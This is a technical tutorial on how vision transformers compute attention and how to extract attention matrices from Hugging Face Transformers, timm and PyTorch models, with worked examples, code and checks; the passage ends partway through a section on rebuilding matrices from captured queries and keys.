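# Extracting attention maps from vision transformers and judging what they show

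## How a vision transformer computes attention

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes the words of a text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to image classification with as few changes as possible. In every layer, the network computes attention matrices, which are tables of numbers that set how strongly each patch draws on every other patch. Researchers and engineers extract these matrices from trained models and lay them over the image as heat maps, usually hoping to see which parts of the image a prediction depends on. How well the heat maps show this depends on how the matrices are computed, and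 the calculation is short enough to follow in full for one image.

### From pixels to tokens

The example throughout is ViT-B/16, the "Base" model with 16×16-pixel patches. It has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters, and it is the default configuration in *Vision Transformer (ViT)*, the model's documentation page in the Hugging Face software library. The input is a 224×224-pixel colour image. Since 224/16 = 14, the image is divided into a 14×14 grid of 196 patches.

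Each patch holds 16×16×3 = 768 pixel values. The model flattens them into a list and multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a vector of width D. In ViT-B/16, D happens to be 768 too, so the two sizes are easy to confuse when reading array shapes. In the larger ViT-L/16, a patch still has 768 pixel values, but its vector has 1,024 entries.

Each vector in the resulting sequence is called a token. The model adds a CLS token (short for "classification") before the 196 patch tokens, making 197 in total. The CLS token does not correspond to any part of the image. It starts as the same learned vector for every input, and the classifier takes its state after the last layer as input. Some later models also add register tokens, which are learned and do not correspond to any patch.

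Attention does not account for the order of the tokens, so shuffling them shuffles the outputs in the same way. The model therefore adds a learned position vector to each of the 197 tokens before the first layer. At the start of training, these vectors carry no information about where a patch sits in the two-dimensional grid. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, nearby patches have similar position vectors, as do patches in the same row or column.

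### Inside one layer

The 197×768 table of token states now passes through the 12 layers. Each layer adds something to the table and never overwrites it, which is why people call the running table the residual stream. If Z is the table on entry, the layer computes

Z′ = Z + MSA(LN(Z))

Z″ = Z′ + MLP(LN(Z′))

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. MSA is multi-head self-attention, described below. The MLP is a two-layer network that widens each token's vector to 3,072 numbers and then shrinks it back to 768.

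Normalisation and the MLP process each token separately. Attention is the only step at which tokens exchange information, so anything the CLS token holds about the image must have reached it through attention, which is a good reason to examine attention. Attention weights become harder to interpret with depth, because after the first layer the token at a given patch position already contains information from other patches. A weight on that token in layer 10 therefore applies to the mixture.

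Within the attention step, several computations run in parallel. Each is a head, and ViT-B/16 has 12 per layer. A head multiplies every normalised token by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The model divides its width evenly among the heads, so each of these vectors has d = 768/12 = 64 entries. (In the default configuration, the projections also add a learned bias.) Stacking the vectors of all 197 tokens gives the matrices Q, K and V, and the head then computes

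A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), output = AV

Entry (i, j) of QKᵀ is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Softmax exponentiates every score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so that each row becomes a set of positive weights that sum to 1. The result, A, is the attention matrix of that head in that layer. Multiplying A by V gives the head's output for each token, which is a weighted average of all the value vectors.

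Dividing by √d limits how far apart the scores spread. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of a query and a key were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d. With large d, the unscaled scores would spread so far apart that softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token. They suspected that learning would then stall, because softmax has extremely small gradients there.

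Finally, the model concatenates the outputs of the 12 heads, which restores the width of 768, and multiplies the result by another learned matrix, the output projection. The layer adds this product to the residual stream. The shapes for a single image are as follows.

| Quantity | Shape in ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|
| Image | 224 × 224 × 3 |
| Flattened patches | 196 × 768 |
| Embedded patches | 196 × 768 |
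| Token states, with CLS | 197 × 768 |
| Position vectors | 197 × 768 |
| Query, key or value matrix of one head | 768 × 64 |
| Q, K and V of one head | 197 × 64 each |
| Scores QKᵀ/√d of one head | 197 × 197 |
| Attention matrix A of one head | 197 × 197 |
| AV of one head | 197 × 64 |
| All 12 heads side by side | 197 × 768 |
| Output projection matrix | 768 × 768 |
| Addition to the residual stream | 197 × 768 |
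| Hidden layer of the MLP | 197 × 3,072 |
| Final CLS state, read by the classifier | 768 |

### Rows and columns

Row i of A holds the weights with which token i averages the values of all 197 tokens, itself included. If the weights were equal, each would be 1/197, or about 0.005. Column j holds the weights that token j receives from every token, and these need not sum to 1. A token that receives little attention from the others has a column near zero. An attention sink is a token that receives much of the attention from most queries, largely regardless of content, so most of its column has large entries.

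The two directions are easy to mix up in code, and the mistake raises no error because the matrix is square. But the matrix is not symmetric. Queries and keys come from different learned projections, so the weight that patch 40 puts on patch 90 does not determine the weight that patch 90 puts on patch 40.

The first row of each attention matrix holds the CLS token's weights and matters most for classification. In the last layer, it is the only row that affects the classification, because the classifier uses only the final CLS state. The other 196 rows update patch tokens that no later step uses. In earlier layers, every row can have an effect, because the CLS token may draw on the updated patch tokens in later layers.

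### One row by hand

A small example with three tokens and d = 4 shows what a row contains. One token's query is (2, 0, 0, 0), and the three keys are (2, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0.

Softmax exponentiates these to 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which total 11.107. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. On a heat map, the first token would be bright, the second dim and the third barely visible. Without the division by √d, the weights would have been 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, much more concentrated on the first token.

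Each token also has a value vector, which can have a different number of entries from the queries and keys. Two are enough here: (0.1, 0) for the first token, (1, 0) for the second and (0, 1) for the third.

| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Length of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | (0.1, 0) | (0.067, 0) | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.245 | (1, 0) | (0.245, 0) | 0.245 |
| 3 | 0.090 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.090) | 0.090 |

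The head's output is the sum of the fourth column, (0.311, 0.090). The first token receives two thirds of the attention but contributes the shortest of the three vectors in the sum. Setting its value to zero moves the output by 0.067. Setting the third token's value to zero moves the output by more, even though that token's weight is only 0.090.

### Why weight and contribution come apart

The example follows an argument in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020). Because the value and output projections are both linear, one can merge them into a single transformation f. The output of a head for token i is then the sum of A_ij f(x_j) over all tokens j. Each term is the product of a weight and a transformed vector, but an attention matrix contains only the weights. The paper proposes measuring the length of the whole product instead of the weight alone.

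They tried this on BERT, a language model with the same 12 layers and 12 heads as ViT-B/16, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage and carries no meaning. Measured by length, the token's contribution was small, because larger weights tended to go with shorter transformed vectors. Across heads and passages, the rank correlation between the separator's weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69. For ordinary words it was −0.06, and the lengths typically varied by only about 22% around their mean. The weights were therefore badly misleading for a few special tokens but a fair rough guide for the rest, which is a milder problem than the toy example might suggest.

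One reason heads behave like this is that each row of A has to sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add for a token must still put its weight somewhere. It can put that weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, which leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) describes heads that learn this "no-op", and studies both vision transformers and language models.

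*Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) makes the same case against reading weights alone in vision transformers. A background patch with a high weight may add little if the layer turns it into a short vector, or one pointing away from the original, while a patch on the object can matter despite a low weight. The paper writes the layer's output as Z plus the sum over heads of AZ̃, where Z̃ holds the transformed tokens (197 × 768 for each head). Z carries each token's previous state forward in full, and no entry of the attention matrix A records this, so the diagonal entry A_ii does not measure how much of itself token i keeps.

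The direction of each vector matters as well as its length, because vectors in a sum can reinforce or oppose one another. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, multiply three quantities: the attention weight, the length of the transformed value relative to the length of the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two. The products sum to 1, and a product is negative when the token's transformed value opposes the output. In the toy example, the products are 0.197, 0.726 and 0.077. The first token now ranks above the third, because its small vector points in roughly the same direction as the output, but it is still far behind the second. Ranking tokens by contribution therefore requires a definition of contribution, and reasonable definitions differ in the details.

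To test their measure, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens in four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, set the transformed values of the top-ranked tokens to zero, and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. They did not remove sink tokens, reasoning that this would confound the comparison. Raw attention weights gave the worst of the four rankings they compared, and each added piece of geometry improved the ranking. The experiment did not include vision transformers, though the formula applies to them without change.

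*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much an image token's share of attention can differ from its contribution to the output. The paper studies vision-language models, in which a language model processes image tokens together with text. In four of these models, at the layer where image sinks were strongest, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention that the question paid to the image, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. In the Gemma-4 models, by contrast, the sinks had values of ordinary size and dominated the output of their layers. These measurements come from the language model, not from a ViT, but in a ViT too, two equally bright spots on an attention map can contribute very differently to the output, and the values are needed to tell them apart.

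A token with a tiny value can still affect the output by taking up attention weight that would otherwise go to other tokens. In the toy example, the first token adds almost nothing to the sum, but removing both its key and its value raises the other two weights to 0.731 and 0.269. The output becomes (0.731, 0.269), about 2.4 times as long as before. Deleting a token can therefore give a very different estimate of how much it mattered than zeroing its value, which leaves the other weights unchanged.

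### Matrix, map and explanation

The model's weights and input determine each attention matrix A. The matrix is well defined even when the software uses fused attention, which computes the product of A and the value matrix V without storing A. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the library can return each layer's matrices, after the softmax, in a tensor of shape (batch, heads, tokens, tokens). For one image, ViT-B/16 produces 12 layers × 12 heads = 144 matrices, or about 5.6 million numbers.

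An attention map for this model is a picture with 14×14 = 196 cells. Reducing 5.6 million numbers to 196 requires choices about layers, heads and rows. Papers make these choices differently, so readers can't tell how a map was made if its caption says only "attention map". *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the weights between the CLS token and the patches in the final layer, averaged over heads. It distinguishes this from a feature map, which shows the length of each output token and can look quite different for the same image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also averaged over heads for their published maps, but then multiplied the matrices of all layers together.

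An explanation makes a claim about a prediction, for example that the model answered "toucan" because of certain patches. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes heat maps as claims about which parts of the input are more relevant to the model's decision. Writers often move from the attention matrix to such a claim within a sentence. *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Roy Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022), a popular tutorial, reasons that query and key come from the same image and that "hence the weights determine which part of the image is important". The weights determine how a head averages its values, but not what the values contain or how the classifier uses the result. The same matrices also contribute to the score for every class, so without further information they cannot show why the model preferred one class to another.

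Two common standards for judging an explanation are faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what a person would point to. A map can meet either standard without meeting the other. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) raises the possibility that a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them. For such a classifier, a map that highlights the grass is faithful even though it looks wrong, while one that outlines the cow is plausible but unfaithful.

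The usual check on faithfulness is the deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues defined for pixels. The test removes parts of the image in the order the explanation ranks them, most important first, and tracks the probability of the predicted class. A steep early fall is evidence that the explanation is faithful. The natural unit for a ViT is the patch, so *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) sets the 196 patches to zero one at a time. However, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that deletion scores on a ViT depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels.

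## Making a library return the attention matrices

The main libraries for vision transformers do not store attention matrices by default. They use fused attention, in which a single GPU program (a kernel) computes the attention output and discards the matrix's weights as it goes. The older method, eager attention, computes the output step by step and holds each matrix as an ordinary tensor. Getting the matrices usually requires switching from fused to eager attention and then finding the tensor, and the steps for both differ by library.

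### How a fused kernel avoids the matrix

Fused and eager attention compute the same function. They differ in memory traffic, according to *Attention backends*, a page in the documentation of Hugging Face's Transformers library. Eager attention puts the full attention matrix in memory, which slows the model down, while a fused kernel such as FlashAttention-2 works through small blocks in the GPU's fast on-chip memory.

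Softmax divides every entry by the sum of its whole row, so the kernel keeps running totals as it works through the blocks. In the earlier three-token example, the scaled scores were 2, 1 and 0, and the values were (0.1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the kernel takes the first two tokens as one block and the third as another.

1. The largest score in the first block is 2. The kernel subtracts it from both scores and exponentiates, which gives 1 and 0.368. It keeps their sum, 1.368, and the sum of the values weighted by them, (0.468, 0).
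2. In the second block, the score of 0 becomes exp(0 − 2) = 0.135. The running sum grows to 1.503 and the weighted values to (0.468, 0.135).
3. Dividing the weighted values by the sum gives (0.311, 0.090), the same output as before.

If a later block contains a larger score, the kernel rescales its totals to the new maximum. The first token's attention weight is 1/1.503 = 0.665, but the kernel never computes it, because it has discarded the block by the time it has the full sum. No flag can retrieve the weights from such a kernel afterwards, so getting them requires either running a different computation in its place or recomputing them from the queries and keys.

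Often the only symptom is an empty result. In the forum thread *Attentions not returned from transformers ViT model when using output_attentions=True*, a user requested the attention from Hugging Face's standard ViT and got a tuple of twelve `None` values, one per layer. Moving the request from the loading call to the forward call made no difference, but loading the model with eager attention solved the problem. The same change affected users of timm, another popular model library. After an upgrade, the softmax step was no longer among the operations they could read by name, so extraction code that had worked for years stopped working.

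### What storing the matrices costs

The memory for a full set of matrices is layers × heads × tokens² × bytes per number, and a float32 number takes 4 bytes. The larger ViT-L/16 has 24 layers of 16 heads, as PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vision_transformer* confirms. For one image, that gives:

| Model and image size | Tokens | One layer, all heads | All layers | CLS rows only, all layers |
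|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, 224 pixels | 197 | 1.9 MB | 22.4 MB | 0.11 MB |
| ViT-B/16, 384 pixels | 577 | 16 MB | 192 MB | 0.33 MB |
| ViT-L/16, 512 pixels | 1,025 | 67 MB | 1.6 GB | 1.6 MB |
| ViT-L/16 with four registers, 1,024 pixels | 4,101 | 1.08 GB | 25.8 GB | 6.3 MB |

Doubling the side of the image roughly quadruples the number of tokens and multiplies the memory by about 16. At 224 pixels, even a batch of 32 images needs only about 715 MB. At 1,024 pixels, a single image needs more memory than a 24 GB graphics card has, even before the model is loaded.

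Most of that memory goes to keeping the matrices, since eager attention can otherwise release each layer's matrix before computing the next. Many maps need only a small part of the matrices. A map of the CLS token's attention in the last layer uses one row per head, which for the largest model in the table is 16 × 4,101 numbers, or about 0.26 MB. Methods that multiply the matrices of all layers together need every row, but averaging over heads first reduces 25.8 GB to 1.6 GB.

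Storing the weights in half precision halves any of these figures, but small weights lose precision. Float16 keeps its full relative precision only down to about 0.00006. With 4,101 tokens, the average weight is 0.00024, so weights below about a quarter of the average lose digits.

### Hugging Face Transformers: eager attention and its hooks

For a few images at ordinary resolution, the simplest way in Transformers 5 is to load the model with eager attention and request the attention weights in the forward call.

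```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoImageProcessor, ViTForImageClassification

name = "google/vit-base-patch16-224"
processor = AutoImageProcessor.from_pretrained(name)
model = ViTForImageClassification.from_pretrained(
    name, attn_implementation="eager").eval()

inputs = processor(images=image, return_tensors="pt")   # image: a PIL image
with torch.no_grad():
    outputs = model(**inputs, output_attentions=True)

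attentions = outputs.attentions     # 12 tensors, each (1, 12, 197, 197)
```

Evaluation mode matters if the model uses attention dropout. In training mode, dropout sets some attention weights to zero and enlarges the others, and the returned matrix includes those changes.

A loaded model can also change backend between calls. `model.set_attn_implementation("eager")` switches to eager attention, and the same call with `"sdpa"` switches back to PyTorch's fused function. A large evaluation can therefore use the fused backend for the whole dataset and eager attention for the few images that need inspection. For a model that combines an image encoder with a language model, Hugging Face also accepts a dictionary with one backend per part. Setting `"vision_config"` to `"eager"` and leaving the text part on a fused kernel avoids building long text matrices that won't be inspected.

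Eager code is also the easiest to audit. Hugging Face's announcement, *Transformers v5*, describes keeping the eager function in each model's own file and moving the other backends to a shared interface. Users can check whether a model adds something unusual to its scores by reading the few lines that compute them.

Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* describes how the library then collects the attention weights. In earlier versions, each model's forward method gathered them layer by layer. Version 5 instead uses a decorator, `@capture_outputs`, which attaches forward hooks to chosen modules. A forward hook is a function that PyTorch calls when a module runs, with access to the module's inputs and outputs. A dictionary on the model class, `_can_record_outputs`, specifies which class of module to hook. For attention, the hook takes the second element of the module's output,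 and the decorator collects these elements into `outputs.attentions`. A fused backend leaves that position empty, so a request for attention can fail without an error.

The hooks find their modules by class, so they can miss a layer whose class has been replaced. A model with a custom or quantized attention layer may then predict correctly but return no attention matrices. Transformers has a registry of replacements, which `from_pretrained` uses to update the hooks automatically. A model built directly from a configuration needs an explicit call to `patch_output_recorders(model)`, or the hooks never fire on the new layers.

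This design dates from February 2026. Before that, Transformers replaced the forward method of every relevant module on each call, then restored the originals. Cyrilvallez (2026), in *Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation*, pointed out that two threads using one model would overwrite each other's replacements. In the test script, memory use grew without limit and the collected outputs were "fully random". The new code installs the hooks once, on the first request, and keeps each thread's results separate unless `torch.compile` is in use. The maintainers did not carry the fix back to version 4, so a web demo that runs version 4 and serves several visitors from one model could still mix up their attention maps.

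Collecting the weights adds little time by itself. Cyrilvallez timed a forward pass of an 8-billion-parameter language model at 33.3 milliseconds without collection and 34.1 with it. But both runs used eager attention on sequences of 56 tokens, so the figures don't include the slowdown from giving up the fused kernel, and that slowdown grows with sequence length.

### Registering a function that keeps only some rows

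With `output_attentions=True`, the Transformers library holds every attention matrix in memory until the forward pass ends. A custom attention function is better for high-resolution images because it can keep only the rows needed and discard the rest. The function receives one layer's queries, keys and values and returns the layer's attention output, with the weights as an optional second result.

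```python
from transformers import AttentionInterface

cls_rows = []

def keep_cls_row(module, query, key, value, attention_mask,
                 scaling=None, **kwargs):
    if scaling is None:
        scaling = query.size(-1) ** -0.5
    weights = (query @ key.transpose(-2, -1) * scaling).softmax(dim=-1)
    cls_rows.append(weights[:, :, 0].detach().clone())  # (batch, heads, tokens)
    output = (weights @ value).transpose(1, 2).contiguous()
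    return output, None

AttentionInterface.register("keep_cls_row", keep_cls_row)
model.set_attn_implementation("keep_cls_row")
```

Each stored row contains the same weights the model multiplies by its values in that pass. The function still builds one layer's matrix at a time. In the 1,024-pixel example, the matrix takes about 1.1 GB and the scores before softmax take about as much again, but this total no longer grows with the number of layers. The list of rows does grow with every call, so the calling code should empty it between batches.

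The memory saving depends on both `clone` and `torch.no_grad()`. Without `clone`, the stored row is a view into the full matrix, and PyTorch keeps all 4,101 rows in memory for as long as the view exists. Without `torch.no_grad()` around the forward call, PyTorch saves each layer's softmax output for a possible backward pass. Methods that use the gradient of the attention weights have to keep these outputs in memory, and must also drop `detach`.

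The example ignores `attention_mask`, which is harmless for a plain image encoder because every patch may attend to every other. It would be a serious bug in a language model that generates text, which uses a causal mask to stop each token from attending to later ones. If a user registers an attention function without registering a mask function under the same name, Transformers skips the mask and passes `None`. The model then runs without an error, but its tokens can attend to the text it is supposed to predict. Registering a mask function with `AttentionMaskInterface.register` prevents this, provided the mask comes in the format that the attention function expects. For vision-language models, it is safer to use the custom function only in the image encoder.

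### timm: softmax nodes and dropout hooks

The attention layers in timm, Ross Wightman's library of image models, choose between fused and eager code when they run. Calling `timm.layers.set_fused_attn(False)` or setting the environment variable `TIMM_FUSED_ATTN=0` turns fused attention off everywhere. The call must come before the model is built because each layer copies the setting when it is constructed. In an existing model, setting `block.attn.fused_attn = False` turns fused attention off one block at a time, so it can be disabled in only the layers of interest.

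Turning fusion off makes the attention layer compute the matrix explicitly, but the layer still does not return it. A PyTorch hook cannot attach to the softmax directly, because hooks attach only to modules and the softmax is a function call inside the layer. One solution is torch.fx, PyTorch's tracing tool, which runs the model's code with placeholder inputs and records each operation, including the softmax, as a named node in a graph. Another is to hook the dropout module that timm applies straight after softmax. In evaluation mode, that module passes its input through unchanged, so the hook receives the attention matrix.

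The library's own helper, `AttentionExtract`, supports both methods and is the quickest way to get every layer of a standard model.

```python
import timm, torch
from timm.layers import set_fused_attn
from timm.utils import AttentionExtract

set_fused_attn(False)                        # before create_model
model = timm.create_model("vit_base_patch16_224", pretrained=True).eval()
extract = AttentionExtract(model, method="fx")
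with torch.no_grad():
    maps = extract(x)        # x: a normalised image batch
# "blocks.0.attn.softmax" and so on, each (1, 12, 197, 197)
```

The helper's output does not include the prediction. To get both from one pass, a user can name the wanted nodes directly.

```python
from torchvision.models.feature_extraction import create_feature_extractor

extractor = create_feature_extractor(model, return_nodes={
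    "blocks.11.attn.softmax": "attention",
    "head": "logits"})
```

PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.feature_extraction* explains why the second entry is necessary. The function rewrites the model's graph and removes every node that the requested outputs do not depend on, so requesting only the last softmax would remove the classifier. It also raises an error if a requested node does not exist, so it is less likely than a hook to fail silently. `get_graph_node_names` lists the available nodes. Tracing follows whichever branch the code takes at the time, so changing `fused_attn` afterwards does not affect an existing extractor.

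Tracing fails on many models, though, usually because their Python code branches on the input. The forum thread *Get_graph_node_names() with huggingface transformer models* shows the function failing with an error on a GPT model from Transformers. Hooks don't require tracing, and they can discard unwanted rows as each layer runs, so they work better for large images and unusual models.

```python
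cls_rows, handles = {}, []

def save(layer):
    def hook(module, inputs, output):
        cls_rows[layer] = output[:, :, 0].detach().clone()
    return hook

for i, block in enumerate(model.blocks):
    block.attn.fused_attn = False
    handles.append(block.attn.attn_drop.register_forward_hook(save(i)))

with torch.no_grad():
    logits = model(x)

for handle in handles:
    handle.remove()
assert len(cls_rows) == len(model.blocks)
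```

The final assertion catches the case where fused attention is still on. In that case, timm passes the dropout probability to the kernel as a number and never runs the dropout module, so the hook does not fire and the dictionary stays empty, even though the prediction is correct.

Older recipes replace the attention layer's `forward` method with a copy that also saves the weights. The copy does not include later changes to the library, so it can fail or compute something different after an update. Wightman's *PyTorch Image Models* (2026), the release notes for timm, lists one change of this kind, a March 2026 revision of attention-mask handling in the core ViT code. With a hook, the library's own `forward` method still runs.

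Some vision-language models in Hugging Face Transformers, such as FastVLM, use an image encoder from timm, which does not accept `output_attentions`. For these encoders, the timm hooks are the method to try.

### PyTorch and torchvision

According to PyTorch's *MultiheadAttention*, two arguments control how the built-in attention layer returns its weights, and both are on by default. With `need_weights=True` the layer returns the weights as a second output, and with `average_attn_weights=True` it averages them over heads first. A default call on one image therefore gives one 197×197 matrix for all the heads together. Passing `average_attn_weights=False` keeps the heads separate, in a tensor of shape (1, 12, 197, 197). Setting `need_weights=False` lets the layer use PyTorch's fused function, and the second output is then `None`.

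The documentation also describes an inference fast path, a native routine that runs when the model is in evaluation mode, autograd is off and several other conditions hold. This routine can return the attention weights. The PyTorch source in the forum thread *Using hook to get the gradient of attention map in nn.MultiheadAttention* passes both `need_weights` and `average_attn_weights` to it. When weights are missing, the usual cause is a larger module that calls the attention layer with `need_weights=False`.

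The encoder block in torchvision, PyTorch's companion library for images, fixes this argument at `False` and ignores the second output, and the model has no option to change this. A hook on the attention layer therefore receives `None` in place of the weights, and it is easy to save the wrong tensor instead. In the thread *Issue with Registering Forward Hooks in a Transformer*, the suggested code for ViT-B/32 stores the first output, with shape (1, 50, 768). This is the attention layer's output, one vector of 768 numbers for each of 50 tokens, and it contains no attention weights. Tracing with torch.fx does not help either, because the tracer records each module from `torch.nn` as a single node, without the operations inside it.

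A second hook solves the problem by changing the arguments before the layer runs.

```python
from torchvision.models import vit_b_16, ViT_B_16_Weights

model = vit_b_16(weights=ViT_B_16_Weights.DEFAULT).eval()
maps = []

def request_weights(module, args, kwargs):
    kwargs.update(need_weights=True, average_attn_weights=False)
    return args, kwargs

def keep_weights(module, args, output):
    _, weights = output
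    maps.append(weights.detach())            # (1, 12, 197, 197)

for block in model.encoder.layers:
    block.self_attention.register_forward_pre_hook(request_weights, with_kwargs=True)
    block.self_attention.register_forward_hook(keep_weights)

with torch.no_grad():
    logits = model(x)
```

This is the right route when the question concerns a torchvision checkpoint. For a general look at ViT-B/16, timm or Transformers is less work. The libraries' default checkpoints come from different training runs, so maps from another library's ViT-B/16 do not describe torchvision's default model, which was trained from scratch on ImageNet-1K.

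Home-made transformers often use PyTorch's `nn.TransformerEncoderLayer`, which makes attention weights harder to extract. Its forward method returns a single tensor, according to PyTorch's *TransformerEncoderLayer*. Paul, in *Obtain the attention weights within Transformer class*, traced the missing weights to an internal method that sets `need_weights` to false. One reply in that thread proposed reading `self_attn.in_proj_weight` from the saved parameters. The name is misleading, because that matrix holds the learned projections that produce queries, keys and values, and it is the same for every image.

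The two hooks from the torchvision example also work on this layer's `self_attn` module, but the encoder layer has its own fast path, which can run the entire layer as one native operation without calling the attention module. Calling `torch.backends.mha.set_fastpath_enabled(False)` first prevents this. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.backends.mha* documents that the switch covers both the encoder and the attention layer.

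### Outputs that resemble attention

Searching any of these libraries for "intermediate outputs" leads to functions that return token states from the residual stream. These functions are easy to call and their outputs make attractive heat maps, but the outputs contain no attention weights. The function most likely to cause confusion is timm's `forward_intermediates`, which *PyTorch Image Models* has listed as working on every model since October 2026.

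Feature maps can have shapes much like those of attention tensors. In an example from Hugging Face's *Feature Extraction*, part of the timm documentation, `forward_intermediates` returns twelve tensors of shape (2, 512, 16, 16), one per layer, for a medium-sized ViT with 256-pixel images. Like attention tensors, they have four dimensions, and the last two are equal. But 512 is the width of the token vectors, and 16×16 is the grid of patches. An attention tensor would end in 257×257, because the model has 257 tokens, including one register. The option `features_only=True` also returns feature maps, by default from only the last three layers of a ViT.

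| Call | Content | Shape for ViT-B/16, one 224-pixel image |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers, `output_attentions=True` with eager attention | Attention matrices | 12 × (1, 12, 197, 197) |
| Transformers, `output_hidden_states=True` | Token states | 13 × (1, 197, 768) |
| timm, softmax node or dropout hook | Attention matrices | 12 × (1, 12, 197, 197) |
| timm, `forward_intermediates` | Token states arranged as a grid | 12 × (1, 768, 14, 14) |
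| timm, `forward_features` | Final token states | (1, 197, 768) |
| `MultiheadAttention`, first output | Attention output of one layer | (1, 197, 768) |
| `MultiheadAttention`, second output by default | Average over heads in one layer | (1, 197, 197) |

### The CLIP regression of 2026

Even with the correct settings, a library can compute attention weights but fail to return them. This happened in Transformers 5 with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder, which is often a ViT. A user could request attention in the documented way and receive correct image features, but find that `vision_outputs.attentions` was `None`.

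The fault, which was unrelated to fused kernels, occurred in the last step of the forward method, according to the commit *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned*. CLIP's image and text encoders did not copy the attention weights and hidden states into the object they returned. The commit added the missing fields to the return statements.

CLIP's unusual class structure made it fragile in other ways. Its public `CLIPVisionModel` was a thin wrapper around an inner class, which other models used directly. Cyrilvallez found that the inner class was not of the type needed to record its own outputs, and changed it along with similar classes in two related model families. Around the same time, yukiu00 (2026) reported in *Fix CLIPVisionModel hidden_states issue in Llava convergence test for transformers v5* that reloading CLIP's Python module made its hidden states disappear. Reloading creates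 new copies of the classes, which is probably why code that finds layers by class no longer found them. The loss was noticed only because a test crashed when it tried to index into `None`.

Code that reads outputs by position can read the wrong field when one is missing. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* says the returned object can be used like a tuple, and the tuple form leaves out fields that are `None`. If a user requests both hidden states and attention, the attention normally comes last. When it is missing, the last element is the hidden states, and a script may plot those instead. Reading `outputs.attentions` by name avoids this.

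A few assertions catch weights that are missing, have the wrong shape or do not sum to 1.

```python
def check(attentions, layers, heads, tokens):
    assert attentions is not None and len(attentions) == layers
    for a in attentions:
        assert a is not None and a.shape[1:] == (heads, tokens, tokens)
        assert (a.sum(dim=-1) - 1).abs().max() < 1e-3

check(outputs.attentions, layers=12, heads=12, tokens=197)
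```

The shape test rejects feature maps and head averages. The row-sum test rejects raw attention scores and matrices altered by dropout, though half-precision weights need a looser tolerance. A custom attention function can also be checked by running the same image through the default backend and comparing the class scores, which should agree up to rounding. This comparison catches a forgotten scaling factor or a skipped causal mask, since either error changes the class scores but still produces rows that sum to 1 and a plausible picture.

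## Rebuilding the matrix from captured queries and keys

A fused kernel discards the attention weights, but it takes the queries and keys as ordinary tensors. In most vision transformers, a linear layer produces those tensors shortly before the kernel runs. A PyTorch forward hook on that layer can save its output, which is enough to compute the attention matrix afterwards. The model still uses the fused kernel, and the map comes from the same forward pass as the prediction.

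Because the matrix is reconstructed, it may not match the one the model computed. If the user's code omits a step or slices a tensor wrongly, the result is usually still a table of positive weights with the right shape, and a heat map made from it can look convincing. Capturing the tensors takes only a few lines of code, but checking the rebuilt matrix takes more care.

### Capturing the projection

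DeiT-Tiny is a convenient model to work through by hand. Hugging Face's *Data-efficient Image Transformer (tiny-sized model)* lists it at 5 million parameters, with 224-pixel images and 16×16-pixel patches. It has 12 layers and 197 tokens, like ViT-B/16. But its tokens have width 192, and each layer has only 3 heads of width 64. In timm, a single linear layer, `qkv`, computes the queries, keys and values together, so its output has 3 × 192 = 576 entries per token.

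```python
import timm, torch

model = timm.create_model("deit_tiny_patch16_224", pretrained=True).eval()
attn = model.blocks[-1].attn                 # last layer
captured = {}

def save_qkv(module, args, output):
    captured["qkv"] = output.detach()

handle = attn.qkv.register_forward_hook(save_qkv)
try:
    with torch.no_grad():
        logits = model(x)                    # x: a normalised image batch
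finally:
    handle.remove()
```

The hook function should not return anything, because a returned value replaces the module's output, as PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* explains. A hook that returned a rounded copy would change the prediction without raising an error. That page describes a global hook, which fires for every module and which PyTorch intends only for debugging and profiling. The method in the example attaches the hook to one layer.

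Removing the hook matters most in notebooks, where each run of the cell that registers it adds another hook and the old ones keep running on every later image. Old hooks that write to a dictionary only waste time and memory, but those that append to a list create duplicate entries, so the twelfth item may no longer belong to the twelfth layer.

Evaluation mode matters because the fused kernel applies attention dropout after the softmax. The hook captures the queries and keys but not which weights the kernel dropped, so in training mode with nonzero dropout, the rebuilt matrix differs from the one the model used. Forgetting `eval()` is harmless with timm's default DeiT-Tiny because all its dropout probabilities are zero, but a fine-tuned model may have nonzero ones.

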